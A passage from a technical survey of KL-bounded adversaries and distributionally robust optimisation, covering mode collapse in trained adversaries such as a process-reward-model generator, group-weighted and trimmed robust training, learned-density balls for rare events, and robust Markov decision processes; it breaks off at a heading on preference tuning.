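Some papers argue that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) argues this for a trained adversary. A process reward model judges each step of a solution, not just the final answer. The adversary, a language model called the generator, rewrites correct steps of mathematical solutions to make them wrong. The generator receives +1 if the reward model accepts the wrong step, 0 if the reward model catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model learns from these steps. Both players' objectives include a KL penalty for moving away from their initial models and a bonus for entropy.

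In their proof, Juneja and colleagues hold the reward model fixed and leave out the entropy bonus. The generator's optimum is then the tilted distribution, proportional to P(z)·exp(score/τ). The exponential is always positive, so the optimum gives every possible step a positive probability if P does. They conclude that the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

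The theorem is correct, but it rules out very little. Suppose two steps are equally likely under P, but one always fools the reward model and the other is always caught. Their scores differ by 1. At τ = 0.1, the optimum favours the first by exp(1/0.1) = e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. If these were the only two options, 10,000 samples would have a 36% chance of including the second at all. Both options have positive probability, but in practice the adversary produces only one. Juneja and colleagues do note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring options as τ approaches zero.

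A language model's output layer gives every possible sequence a positive probability whatever the training objective, so even a badly collapsed generator would satisfy a condition that only requires positive probability. *ProteinZero* (2025), on protein design, similarly proves that a KL term rules out putting all the probability on a single output. Moving a tiny share ε away from that output lowers the divergence by about ε·log(1/ε), which outweighs any loss of reward proportional to ε. The argument works only for tiny shares, so the optimum could still put 99.99% of the probability on one output.

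Juneja and colleagues did not measure how varied the generator's errors were. Language models guided by their reward model were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the strongest trained alternative. Removing the entropy bonus lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9% in one set of tests, which may reflect less varied errors or just less stable training. The reward model also kept missing solutions that apply a theorem without checking its conditions. The researchers suspect that the generator struggles to produce such mistakes. If so, it had missed a mode even though every mistake had positive probability. They say they don't claim to find the equilibrium of the game.

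### What a KL limit does restrict

A KL limit restricts concentration more than omission. At radius ρ, the adversary can't put all its weight on a group whose share under P is below exp(−ρ), although with n equally weighted examples this limit disappears at ρ = log n. Dropping a small group takes much less divergence. If the adversary removes a group with share α and scales up everything else equally, KL(Q‖P) is −log(1 − α), which is 0.105 nats for a 10% group and 0.01 nats for a 1% group. Any radius large enough to be useful therefore lets the adversary ignore small groups completely, including ones on which the model does badly.

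A KL penalty can be a stronger barrier when outputs are long, because it adds up over the words. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies language models that train without correct answers and are rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own attempts. Such a model could stop reasoning and produce the same answer every time. If this changes the probabilities noticeably at a fixed fraction of positions, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 nats at each of 500 positions, or 5 nats in total. At τ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5, which is substantial next to a maximum reward of 1. At τ = 0.001 it is 0.005, which is too small to be much of a barrier.

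### How concentrated the exact optimum is

GX-Chen and colleagues ask what the objective would produce if training worked perfectly. For two outcomes y and z, the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

log( Q_τ(y)/Q_τ(z) ) = log( P(y)/P(z) ) + (ℓ(y) − ℓ(z))/τ.

Language-model training often uses a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two outcomes multiplies the optimal policy's odds of the higher-reward one by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. No training method can optimise this objective and keep both outcomes, because the optimum puts almost all the probability on one of them.

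When the rewards are equal, the second term is zero and the outcomes keep their odds from P for any τ. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, since a correct but unusual answer stays unusual. This is the intended behaviour for a robust adversary, since groups with equal losses should keep their relative sizes.

When groups differ in both their losses and their shares of the data, τ determines which group gets more weight. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the data with a loss of 1, and another makes up 1% with a loss of 2. The two groups get equal weight at τ = 1/log 10 ≈ 0.43. At τ = 1 the common group has 3.7 times the weight of the rare one, and at τ = 0.1 the rare group has about 2,200 times the weight of the common one. Both get substantial weight only over a limited range of temperatures, and that range moves as the model learns.

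If every answer is either right or wrong, many outcomes tie for the highest score. Dymetman proves that in this case, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct answers as the temperature τ falls. So when many examples tie, a low temperature doesn't make the exact optimum collapse onto one of them. If a trained adversary collapses this way, the cause must lie in the network or its training.

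### Limited models and the path of training

Dymetman's main example separates the target from what a limited model can represent. An answer consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible answers are correct. The base model gets 35% right. The trained model is a bigram model, which generates each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when it generates the third.

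At τ = 0.1, the exact optimum spreads its weight over all nine correct answers and is right more than 99.9% of the time. At the same τ, the bigram model put 97% of its weight on 000 alone. At τ = 0.2, it put 97% on 000, 111 and 222 combined.

The restriction to a bigram model, which Dymetman gives as the cause of the collapse, explains only the fall from nine answers to three. To be right every time, a bigram model must always pair a given middle token with the same first and last token, so it can use at most three of the nine correct answers. It can produce 000, 111 and 222 by copying the previous token, and this is just as accurate as producing only 000. From Dymetman's figures, the best mixture of the three has a divergence from the base model of about 1.7 nats, compared with 2.2 for 000 alone. A perfect optimiser would therefore have kept all three, so the fall from three to one must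 come from gradient training.

Dymetman found direct evidence of such an effect in an unrestricted model. The model could represent the exact target, but gradient training from the base model still collapsed at low temperatures. Early in training, the gradient towards correct answers is so steep that the model gets trapped near a single correct answer.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the training process itself. Their theorem concerns a model that maximises expected reward alone, with no KL term, using an adjustable score for each outcome and infinitely small gradient steps. If outcome i has probability p_i and its reward exceeds the current average by a_i, then

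d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j.

The probabilities of two equally good outcomes with above-average rewards therefore move apart, because the more likely one gets the larger update. Sinha and colleagues describe this as exponential growth in the odds, but a_i shrinks as training succeeds, which slows the growth. Suppose two good outcomes with a reward of 1 start at 30% and 20%, and a bad outcome with a reward of 0 starts at 50%. Solving the equation shows that the odds between the good outcomes rise from 1.5 to 4.8 by the time the bad one falls to 1%, and to 38 by the time it falls to 0.01%. In the long run the odds grow with the square root of training time, so the collapse still happens, but much more slowly than exponential growth would imply.

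A KL penalty changes this equation. Without the penalty, every split between the good outcomes has the same expected reward, so the path of training decides the split. With it, the optimum has the same odds as P, here 1.5, and the penalty pulls the model back towards those odds with a strength proportional to τ. Sinha and colleagues say the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

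An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that a weak KL penalty often fails to prevent mode collapse. They rewarded a three-billion-parameter language model for answering either "1" or "2". With penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually the one the base model preferred. The exact optimum would have kept the base model's odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

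### Remedies and what they change

Remedies can change either the target distribution or how the network fits it. The table shows the odds at the exact optimum between two options that are equally likely under P and have losses of 2 and 1. The baseline is a KL(Q‖P) penalty with τ = 0.1.

| Change | What it alters | Odds in favour of the harder option |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22,000 to 1 |
| Raise τ to 0.5 | Target | 7.4 to 1 |
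| Add an entropy bonus with coefficient 0.1 | Target | 148 to 1 |
| Fit the network by minimising KL(Q_τ‖Q) | Fit | 22,000 to 1 |
| Penalise KL(P‖Q) instead, with coefficient 0.1 | Target | 20 to 1 |
| Give all losses above a threshold equal weight | Loss | 1 to 1 |
| Divide each loss by the option's current probability | Loss | 2 to 1 |

Raising the temperature τ is the simplest remedy for a concentrated target. It keeps the adversary in the same family of worst cases but makes it weaker. Gradually lowering τ from a high value can also help training. Dymetman found that starting from the solution at a moderate temperature substantially reduced the collapse.

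**Entropy bonuses.** With a bonus of c times the entropy of Q, the optimal Q is proportional to P^(τ/(τ+c))·exp(ℓ/(τ+c)). If P gives equal weight to n examples, this is the same as raising τ to τ + c. If P is a generative model, the bonus also flattens P. With τ = c, a sentence that was 100 times as likely as another under P counts as only ten times as likely, so the adversary may produce stranger text. Rewarding dissimilar outputs is an alternative, but *ProteinZero* acknowledges that its similarity measure can fail to distinguish two opposite clusters from a wide spread, because it depends only on the outputs' average position in an abstract space.

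**The other order of KL.** Reversing the KL can mean two different changes. P-DRO keeps the tilted target and swaps the arguments when fitting the network to it, which helps a limited network cover a broad target but can't broaden a narrow one. GAS-DRO limits KL(P‖Q), which changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a penalty on KL(P‖Q), the optimum is proportional to P/(Λ − ℓ), where Λ is a constant above the largest loss. The odds between points with different losses then grow roughly in proportion to 1/τ instead of exponentially. For the reward gap of 0.1 at a coefficient of 0.001, they are about 200 to 1 instead of 10⁴³ to 1. Points with equal losses still keep their odds from P. The gradient of this objective also differs from that of a covering fit. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) splits the objective's gradient into a reward term and a term that imitates the reference.

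A true covering fit is hard for language models because it requires samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates the target with a group of the model's own answers, weighted by reward, so it can't restore a kind of answer that the model has stopped producing. A robust adversary with a data set for P can avoid this problem by training on reweighted real examples, as P-DRO does. At a low τ, however, a few examples dominate each batch and the fit becomes noisy.

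The evidence on performance is mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues note in *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) that training often raises a model's accuracy on one attempt while lowering its chance of success over many, and they argue that a better choice of divergence can prevent this. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a penalty on KL(P‖Q) did worse in mathematics than one on KL(Q‖P), probably because it kept the answers more random than was useful. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when the KL term limits each update, with steadier learning but lower final performance. The sacrifice can be large: in Dymetman's example, the bigram model that best covered the correct answers was right only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model's 35%. An adversary fitted this way would cover every hard group but barely raise the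 expected loss.

GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but unlikely answers just enough to make all answers above a threshold equally likely at the optimum. In the test with "1" and "2", many runs then gave both answers almost equally often. For an adversary whose reference distribution weights all examples equally, this method replaces every loss above the threshold with a single value, which also keeps one extreme example from receiving most of the weight. But the worst-case guarantee then applies to the altered loss rather than the original.

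Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, so the model's probabilities become proportional to the rewards. On a grid with four equally good regions, a standard method put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus, while theirs covered all four. But if their method were used to train an adversary, the adversary's probabilities would not depend on P. A rare group would get the same weight as a common one with equal loss, and the adversary would no longer approximate the worst distribution in a KL ball.

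Juneja and colleagues train their reward model on errors from both current and earlier versions of the generator, to prevent forgetting. This leaves the target and the fit unchanged. Even if the generator produces only one kind of error at a time, the reward model keeps training on the kinds it produced before. As with P-DRO's stored adversaries, this doesn't help with a failure that no version found.

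## Where KL-robust training is too pessimistic and where it gives no protection

KL-robust training can make a model worse, or fail to make it safer, even when the adversary finds the exact worst case. A KL ball contains many reweightings that will never occur, such as one that favours every mislabelled example at once, and guarding against them reduces accuracy. A ball around a data set also excludes every shift that brings new kinds of input. Increasing the radius makes the loss of accuracy worse and still doesn't cover those shifts.

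### When robust training returns the ordinary classifier

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is its average 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018, first posted in 2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues proved that minimising the worst-case error rate over a KL ball is the same as minimising the ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case rate is below 100%. The same holds for balls built from other divergences of the same family, such as chi-square.

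The proof starts from the fact that all wrong answers have the same loss. If the adversary weights them unevenly, replacing their weights with the average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, by convexity, doesn't increase the divergence. The same is true of the right answers. The adversary therefore needs to choose only the share s of the weight that goes to errors. If the ordinary error rate is e, the divergence is

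s·log(s/e) + (1 − s)·log((1 − s)/(1 − e)).

The KL divergence needed to raise the error rate from e to s falls as e rises towards s, so the adversary uses less of the radius to reach the same s when the classifier makes more errors. For a given radius ρ, the worst-case error rate therefore increases with the ordinary error rate and depends on nothing else about the classifier. At ρ = 0.5, ordinary error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% become worst-case rates of about 38%, 50% and 66%.

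The KL-robust criterion does not depend on which group the errors fall in. Suppose classifier U is wrong on 5% of the data, and all its errors are in a minority group that makes up 10% of the data, so it misclassifies half of that group. Classifier V is wrong on 6% of each group. At radius ρ = 0.154, the worst-case error rate is 20.9% for U and 22.9% for V, so U is better by the robust criterion.

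Training needs a smoother loss than the error count, and a second theorem covers the usual choices, including the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. It assumes that the training distribution is known exactly and that the model can be any function of the input. The robustly trained model then makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier on all inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives nonzero weight. The Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest possible error rate on the training distribution.

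Suppose 70% of patients with one set of symptoms have an illness. Ordinary training with the log loss predicts 70%. If the adversary can only change this share, a radius of 0.05 nats lets it lower the share to 55%, and the robust model predicts 55%. At 0.087 nats the share reaches 50%. The adversary gains nothing by lowering it further, because the ill patients would then have the higher loss. The robust model is therefore less confident than the ordinary one, but it never switches to predicting that these patients are healthy.

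The third theorem covers limited models and finite data, provided the model outputs a single number. Any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. For KL, this steeper loss is proportional to τ·exp(ℓ/τ), where τ is the temperature at that point. If ℓ is the logistic loss and τ = 1, this is the exponential loss plus a constant. For a flexible enough model, both losses lead to the same classifier, but the exponential loss is more sensitive to outliers. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification. In regression, where the training loss is often also the test loss, the steeper loss can give robustness, though it is still more sensitive to outliers.

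These results don't rule out a benefit from robust training. In the example with models A and B, DRO picks B at any radius above 0.0016, because the losses are graded and neither model is best on both groups. A limited model has to compromise between groups, and a steeper loss changes the compromise. Under the third theorem, a different loss would also produce the robust solution, but that solution can still differ from the ordinary one. The theorem also concerns stationary points, so it has little bearing on a large network that stops training early. Training with the exact KL ball raised robust accuracy on BiasedSST, which is consistent with the theorems.

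The problem is more serious in model selection, where choosing a model by its worst-case error rate over an exact KL ball just selects the one with the lowest average error. Michel and colleagues used error counts to choose between RP-DRO models, and in early tests this worked better than using the training loss. That result doesn't apply to their method, because its stored adversaries are networks that can't weight every example freely.

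### One weight for each known group

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. They propose dividing the training data into groups and letting the adversary change how common each group is, but not the mix of examples within it. For KL, the adversary multiplies each group's weight by a factor proportional to exp(R/τ), where R is the group's average loss.

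At ρ = 0.154 the adversary can raise the minority from 10% to 30%, which gives U an error rate of 15% and leaves V's at 6%. The grouped criterion therefore picks V instead of U, so it is no longer equivalent to ordinary error.

The researchers tested linear classifiers with a radius of 0.5 on 12 combinations of data set and grouping, where the groups were either classes or sub-categories of a class. The table shows four of these combinations, with the ordinary error rate followed by the worst-case error rate over the groups in brackets.

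| Data set and grouping | Ordinary training | KL ball, one weight per example | KL ball, one weight per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by class | 15.3% (30.4%) | 15.4% (30.4%) | 18.7% (19.1%) |
| Letter, by class | 14.3% (36.6%) | 15.2% (34.7%) | 19.3% (22.5%) |
| Satimage, by class | 25.2% (39.5%) | 30.8% (47.9%) | 32.2% (39.6%) |
| Letter, by sub-category | 17.5% (52.1%) | 28.0% (60.1%) | 34.2% (43.0%) |

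Training with the ungrouped ball gave a higher worst-case error than ordinary training in nine of the 12 combinations, the same error in one and a lower error in two. Training with the grouped ball beat ordinary training in 11, partly because the test used the same groups and radius as the training. The ungrouped ball's poor results are more informative, because it usually did worse than ordinary training on both measures.

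### Mislabelled examples

Exponential tilting favours mislabelled examples because, once a model has learned the general pattern, they have some of the highest losses in the data.

Michel and colleagues tested the effect of label noise in 2022 by replacing labels in BiasedSST with random ones. At the lowest noise level, where each label had a 10% chance of replacement, average accuracy fell from about 85% to 65% for the methods that compute exact weights (KL, chi-square and CVaR). It fell by only about 5 points for RP-DRO, whose adversary is a neural network.

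BiasedSST has two classes, so about half of the random labels would have matched the originals, leaving only about 5% of the labels wrong. A KL ball of radius 1, the setting in this experiment, lets the adversary raise a 5% group to about 56% of the weight, so more than half of the training weight could fall on wrong labels.

RP-DRO's advantage doesn't come from a milder setting. At its penalty of τ = 0.1, exact tilting would put almost all the weight on wrong labels. RP-DRO's network put less weight on them, probably because random errors have no pattern for it to learn. But the test used only one setting per method, and retuning the radius might have narrowed the gap. Model selection also used robust accuracy on validation data with group labels. At the highest noise level, where each label had a 50% chance of replacement, every method fell to chance accuracy.

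### Trimming the highest losses

Another approach keeps the exact adversary but removes suspicious examples before it acts. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) motivates this with experiments on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-square training gave lower and much less stable accuracy than ordinary training. The researchers then repeatedly removed the 200 examples with the highest loss and retrained, until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. On the remaining data, both robust methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both methods inaccurate and unstable again, but hardly affected ordinary training.

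DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimization, does the trimming during training. For each batch it:

1. sorts the examples by loss,
2. drops the fraction ε with the highest losses, and
3. applies the robust objective to the rest.

The earlier data set with 25 minority examples (loss 2), 25 mislabelled ones (loss 3) and 950 others (loss 0.1) shows when this works. Trimming 2.5% of the data removes exactly the mislabelled examples, and tilting at τ = 1 then gives the minority 15.0% of the weight instead of 10.6%. If the two losses were swapped, trimming would remove the whole minority instead. **Trimming protects a neglected group only if its losses are lower than those of the bad data.**

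The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group.

| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming | Chi-square | Chi-square with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

Trimming helped in every case, though on CelebA the gain for chi-square was well within the margin of error. The researchers chose the settings and the final models using group labels, which a user who doesn't know the groups wouldn't have. They also had to choose ε, and on CelebA the best value was 0.5%, with larger values eventually lowering worst-group accuracy. At 0.5%, a batch needs at least 200 examples for the method to drop even one.

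Zhai and colleagues' theory and experiments cover CVaR and chi-square but not KL, although the same trimming step could precede exponential tilting. Their error bounds apply to the exact minimiser of the trimmed objective, and Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that nobody has shown that the algorithm comes close to it. Li and colleagues argue that divergence balls may be a poor starting point because they amplify outliers. Their method uses a Wasserstein ball and treats bad training data and later shift as separate problems. They prove that it works for linear models with suitable convex losses.

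Later work has extended trimming to other objectives. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds it to a smoother robust criterion and proves a convergence result. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts it to models that predict how long patients survive. The standard loss for these models compares each patient with everyone still at risk, so patients don't have separate losses to sort by. The method instead learns two sets of weights, one that reduces the influence of suspected outliers and one that favours the hardest remaining patients. For ordinary losses, it reduces to DORO with CVaR.

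Kim and colleagues corrupted the survival times of a few per cent of the training patients and measured how often a model ranks two patients in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. For linear models on a breast cancer data set, the score on the worst group was 0.50 with standard training, 0.57 with a chi-square ball and 0.61 with the new method. On a second data set the scores were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.63. These differences were much smaller than the variation between runs, and the new method fitted the average patient worse than standard training did. They chose their settings without group labels, which makes the breast cancer result more relevant to practice than DORO's.

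### Inputs that the data do not contain

Trimming and grouping help when the adversary has too much freedom, but the adversary still cannot represent unseen inputs. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) notes, for the penalised form, that the adversary changes the likelihood ratios of the recorded data but not their support. A larger radius therefore only makes training more conservative about cases already in the data.

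Brenner and Amin (2026), in *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model*, measured this failure in a stock-ordering problem. A shop orders five products at 1 per unit, and unmet demand costs up to 100 per unit, so the best order depends on the top 1% of demand. In a record of 16 periods, a given product's demand has an 85% chance of never reaching that level. If an order already covers the highest demand on record, reweighting the record gives no reason to order more. In their tests, optimising over a KL ball around the record cost about as much as using no robustness, whatever the length of the record.

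A Wasserstein ball can include higher demands, but some of them may be impossible. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) addresses this in planning by adding a KL term to the Wasserstein distance. The term penalises large relative increases in the probability of rare extremes. This makes plans less cautious, but it also limits the adversary to outcomes that the reference distribution includes.

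### A ball around a learned density

Brenner and Amin keep the KL(Q‖P) ball but centre it on a density model fitted to the record, such as a log-normal distribution or a normalising flow (a neural network that turns simple random noise into realistic samples and gives their exact probabilities). The adversary can then raise the weight of a high-loss event that is absent from the record, starting from the probability the model gives it. The generative model stays as trained because it is the centre of the ball, rather than the adversary as in P-DRO and GAS-DRO, so the exponential tilt still gives the worst case.

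Each scenario adds another copy of the later decisions to the optimisation problem, so only a few are computationally feasible, and a small random sample would miss the rare events that matter. The method therefore repeatedly draws samples from the model, tilts them towards high cost under the current decision, picks new scenarios from the tilted distribution, and solves the problem again. Importance weights on the scenarios correct for the biased sampling and keep the ball centred on an estimate of P.

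The table shows the median cost above the best possible, in per cent, after four kinds of shift in demand. The records had 16 periods.

| Method | All demand higher | Larger extremes | Surges in other products | Surges coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 643 | 154 | 434 | 244 |
| KL ball around the record | 647 | 155 | 435 | 227 |
| Wasserstein ball around the record | 80 | 39 | 92 | 154 |
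| KL ball around a log-normal model | 52 | 52 | 47 | 31 |
| KL ball around a normal model | 229 | 104 | 158 | 49 |

The learned centre helps most when surges that used to hit one product at a time hit all five together. The fitted model gives these joint surges some probability, whereas a Wasserstein adversary must use some of its radius to move every product's demand at once.

The advantage shrinks with more data. With 128 periods, the Wasserstein ball did better when all demand rose (24% against 35%) and when surges hit other products (30% against 35%). It did better on larger extremes at every record length. Brenner and Amin also tested their method on planning the Texas power grid, comparing it with a KL ball around recorded days that they had shifted towards higher cost. Their method saved 2.3 to 6.5 billion dollars a year in an unusually extreme test year when it had half a year of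 data, and 0.07 to 0.76 billion when it had five years.

A KL ball around a bad model can also do worse than no robustness. With 128 periods and higher demand, using a ball around a normal distribution cost 250% more than the optimum, compared with 129% more without robustness. The normal model puts too little probability on high demand, and the radius doesn't correct for this.

A log-normal demand distribution has a tail so heavy that, if costs keep growing with demand, the exact worst-case cost over a KL ball centred on it is infinite at any positive radius. The computed worst case is finite only because the method uses a finite set of scenarios, so it depends on which scenarios the method drew.

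The ball contains the real future distribution only if ρ is at least KL(future‖P). This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that happens. Part of it comes from the model's error, which can't be measured from the record. Brenner and Amin therefore choose the radius by experiment and give no finite-sample guarantee.

### What the robust loss guarantees

Let R be the distribution the model is used on, and let W be the model's highest expected loss over the distributions in the ball. If the ball contains R, the model's expected loss under R is at most W. Otherwise this bound isn't guaranteed, though it may still hold for a particular model.

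The identity behind the Donsker-Varadhan formula gives the exact difference:

W − E_R[ℓ] = τ·(ρ − KL(R‖P)) + τ·KL(R‖Q_τ),

where Q_τ is the worst distribution and τ its temperature. The first term is the part of the radius that the real shift didn't use. The second measures how far the real shift differs from the worst one. The table works this out for model A at ρ = 0.154, where W = 0.67 and the worst case is a minority of 30%.

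| Actual minority share | Actual loss | W minus actual loss | From unused radius | From a different direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.214 | 0.456 | 0.202 | 0.254 |
| 20% | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.036 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.860 | −0.190 | −0.222 | 0.032 |

At 6%, more than half of the excess comes from the direction of the shift. At 40%, the shift exceeds the radius and the actual loss is higher than W.

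A loose bound does damage only when it changes which model is chosen. At a minority share of 6%, model B, which DRO chooses, has a loss of 0.312, so guarding against a larger minority raised the loss by 0.098.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, turn this trade-off into a bound for Wasserstein balls. They look at the robust model's excess loss, which is its loss on the real distribution minus the lowest loss that any model could achieve there. If the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the data move, the excess is at most the sum of:

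- L times the distance from the real distribution to the nearest point of the ball, which is zero if the ball contains it
- the largest increase in loss that the ball allows for the model that is best on the training distribution
- the lowest achievable loss on the training distribution minus the lowest on the real one
- a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n

Raising the radius shrinks the first term of the bound and increases the second. Without information about the shift, the bound doesn't determine the best radius. DRO does well when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't. Robust satisficing can do better if the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated.

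The second and third terms above carry over to KL. If the ball contains R, the robust model's loss under R is at most its own worst case, which is at most the ordinary model's worst case. Apart from sampling error, this gives both terms, and the argument works for any kind of ball. The first term doesn't carry over, because a slightly altered image is close to the original in Wasserstein distance but infinitely far from the data in KL divergence.

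### What each restriction requires

A smaller set of distributions makes training less pessimistic, but only knowledge about future shifts can justify leaving distributions out. Michel and colleagues argue that a useful set must meet two conditions: it covers the shifts that matter, and a single model can do well on every distribution in it as well as on the real data. They add that meeting the second condition often requires limiting the set to shifts that change how often each input occurs but not the probability of each label given the input.

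If the adversary can change only how common each input is, it can make patients with certain symptoms more common, but if 70% of those patients were ill before the shift, 70% must still be ill after it. For a completely flexible model, the same predictions are best under every permitted shift, so robust training changes only less flexible models. The restriction is hard to apply exactly because most inputs appear only once in a data set, and the adversary has to estimate each input's average loss from similar inputs.

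The restriction holds if the next hospital has more patients with these symptoms and the same share of them are ill, but not if the illness itself is more common there. When the overall odds of illness double and the illness causes the same symptoms as before, the share of patients with these symptoms who are ill rises from 70% to 82%. An adversary with one weight for ill patients and another for healthy ones covers this case.

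| Restriction | What the user has to know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per group | A group label for every training example | The mix within a group changes |
| Shifts in inputs only | That labels depend on inputs in the same way everywhere | The same input starts to mean something else |
| Neural network as adversary | Roughly what kinds of pattern a shift could follow | The network can't recognise the neglected group |
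| Trimming | The approximate share of bad examples | A neglected group has higher losses than the bad examples |
| Ball around a learned density | A type of model that extrapolates correctly | The model gives real events too little probability |

A larger radius doesn't help if the adversary is restricted to reweighting the wrong groups. If the groups are "blond" and "not blond", for example, the adversary can't raise the share of men among the blond photographs at any radius.

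## KL-bounded adversaries in reinforcement learning and language-model tuning

In reinforcement learning, a program takes a long sequence of actions and the adversary can interfere at every step, so a small radius at each step can add up to a large one overall. Language-model tuning usually treats a whole response as a single action, and the adversary reweights the data recording which responses people prefer.

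### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of acting over time. At each step the program observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a random reward R and moves to a random next state s′. The distributions of R and s′ depend only on s and a. Rewards t steps ahead count for γᵗ of their value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If V(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

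V(s) = max over a of { E[R] + γ·E[V(s′)] }.

In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary can change both distributions. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning*, put a KL ball of the same radius around each. If P_R and P_S are the reference distributions of the reward and the next state for a given s and a, the robust Bellman equation is

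V(s) = max over a of { min over Q_R of E[R] + γ · min over Q_S of E[V(s′)] },

where KL(Q_R‖P_R) ≤ ρ and KL(Q_S‖P_S) ≤ ρ. The dual formula, in its version for rewards, turns each minimum into a search over one temperature:

min over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[X] = max over τ > 0 of { −τ·log E_P[exp(−X/τ)] − τρ }.

Here X is R in the first search and V(s′) in the second. A program can start with any guess for V and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge.

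Suppose a machine earns 1 per step if it runs fast, with a 5% risk of breaking down for good, and 0.7 if it runs slowly, with a 1% risk. Let γ be 0.9.

| | Breakdown risk | Total reward | Worst-case risk at ρ = 0.1 | Worst-case total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5% | 6.90 | 17.3% | 3.91 |
| Slow | 1% | 6.42 | 8.1% | 4.06 |

Ordinary planning runs the machine fast, and robust planning runs it slowly.

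The equation works because the adversary chooses independently for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. Its choice in one state doesn't reduce the radius available in another, so the program can solve each state's problem separately. Wang and colleagues note that this also makes a fixed rule that ignores the past optimal for both players. But independent choices can combine shifts that would never occur together. For example, the adversary can give a delivery robot a headwind on every street, whichever way the robot turns.

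### How the radius adds up over a trajectory

By the chain rule for KL, the divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, if both use the same policy (the rule for choosing actions). A radius of 0.1 nats per step so allows up to 10 nats over 100 steps, or 20 if the adversary has a separate ball of the same radius for rewards.

Ten nats is a large divergence. If someone repairs the slow machine immediately after each breakdown, the adversary raises the expected number of breakdowns in 100 steps from 1 to 8. Under the reference distribution, 8 or more would happen about once in 120,000 runs. Without repairs, the adversary uses only about 1.2 nats on average, because it has nothing left to change once the machine breaks.

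A limit per step is still stricter than a single ball of 10 nats around the whole trajectory, because the adversary can't use the whole radius at one step. For example, splitting 0.154 nats evenly over 100 steps lets the adversary raise a 1% breakdown risk to only 1.6% at each step, whereas using the full amount at one step would let it raise the risk there to about 10%.

### How many samples robust reinforcement learning needs

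The program usually has to learn the reference distributions from samples. The table shows how several upper bounds on the number of samples needed depend on ρ and on p, the smallest positive probability of any reward or transition. All the bounds also grow with the number of states and actions, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

| Kind of method | Growth of the bound with p and ρ |
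|---|---|
| Estimates the whole process first, best earlier bound | 1/(p·ρ²) |
| Learns values directly, earlier bound | 1/(p⁶·ρ⁴) |
| Learns values directly, new bound | 1/p³, if ρ is below p/24 |

The earlier bounds on the number of samples go to infinity as ρ shrinks to zero, even though the problem then approaches ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs only a finite number. Wang and colleagues proved a bound that stays finite. Where it applies, their bound is at least 576 times smaller than the best earlier one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

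That range is narrow, though. If the rarest transition has a probability of 1%, the radius must be below 0.00042 nats, which lets the adversary raise that probability only to about 1.3%. The radius in the machine example is 240 times this limit.

As in ordinary DRO, the sample must be large enough to contain the rare outcomes that the adversary can exploit. The new method also needs a simulator that can produce outcomes for every state and action, and it stores a value for each pair, so it can't be used on problems with as many possible states as written text has.

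### Two KL terms in preference tuning

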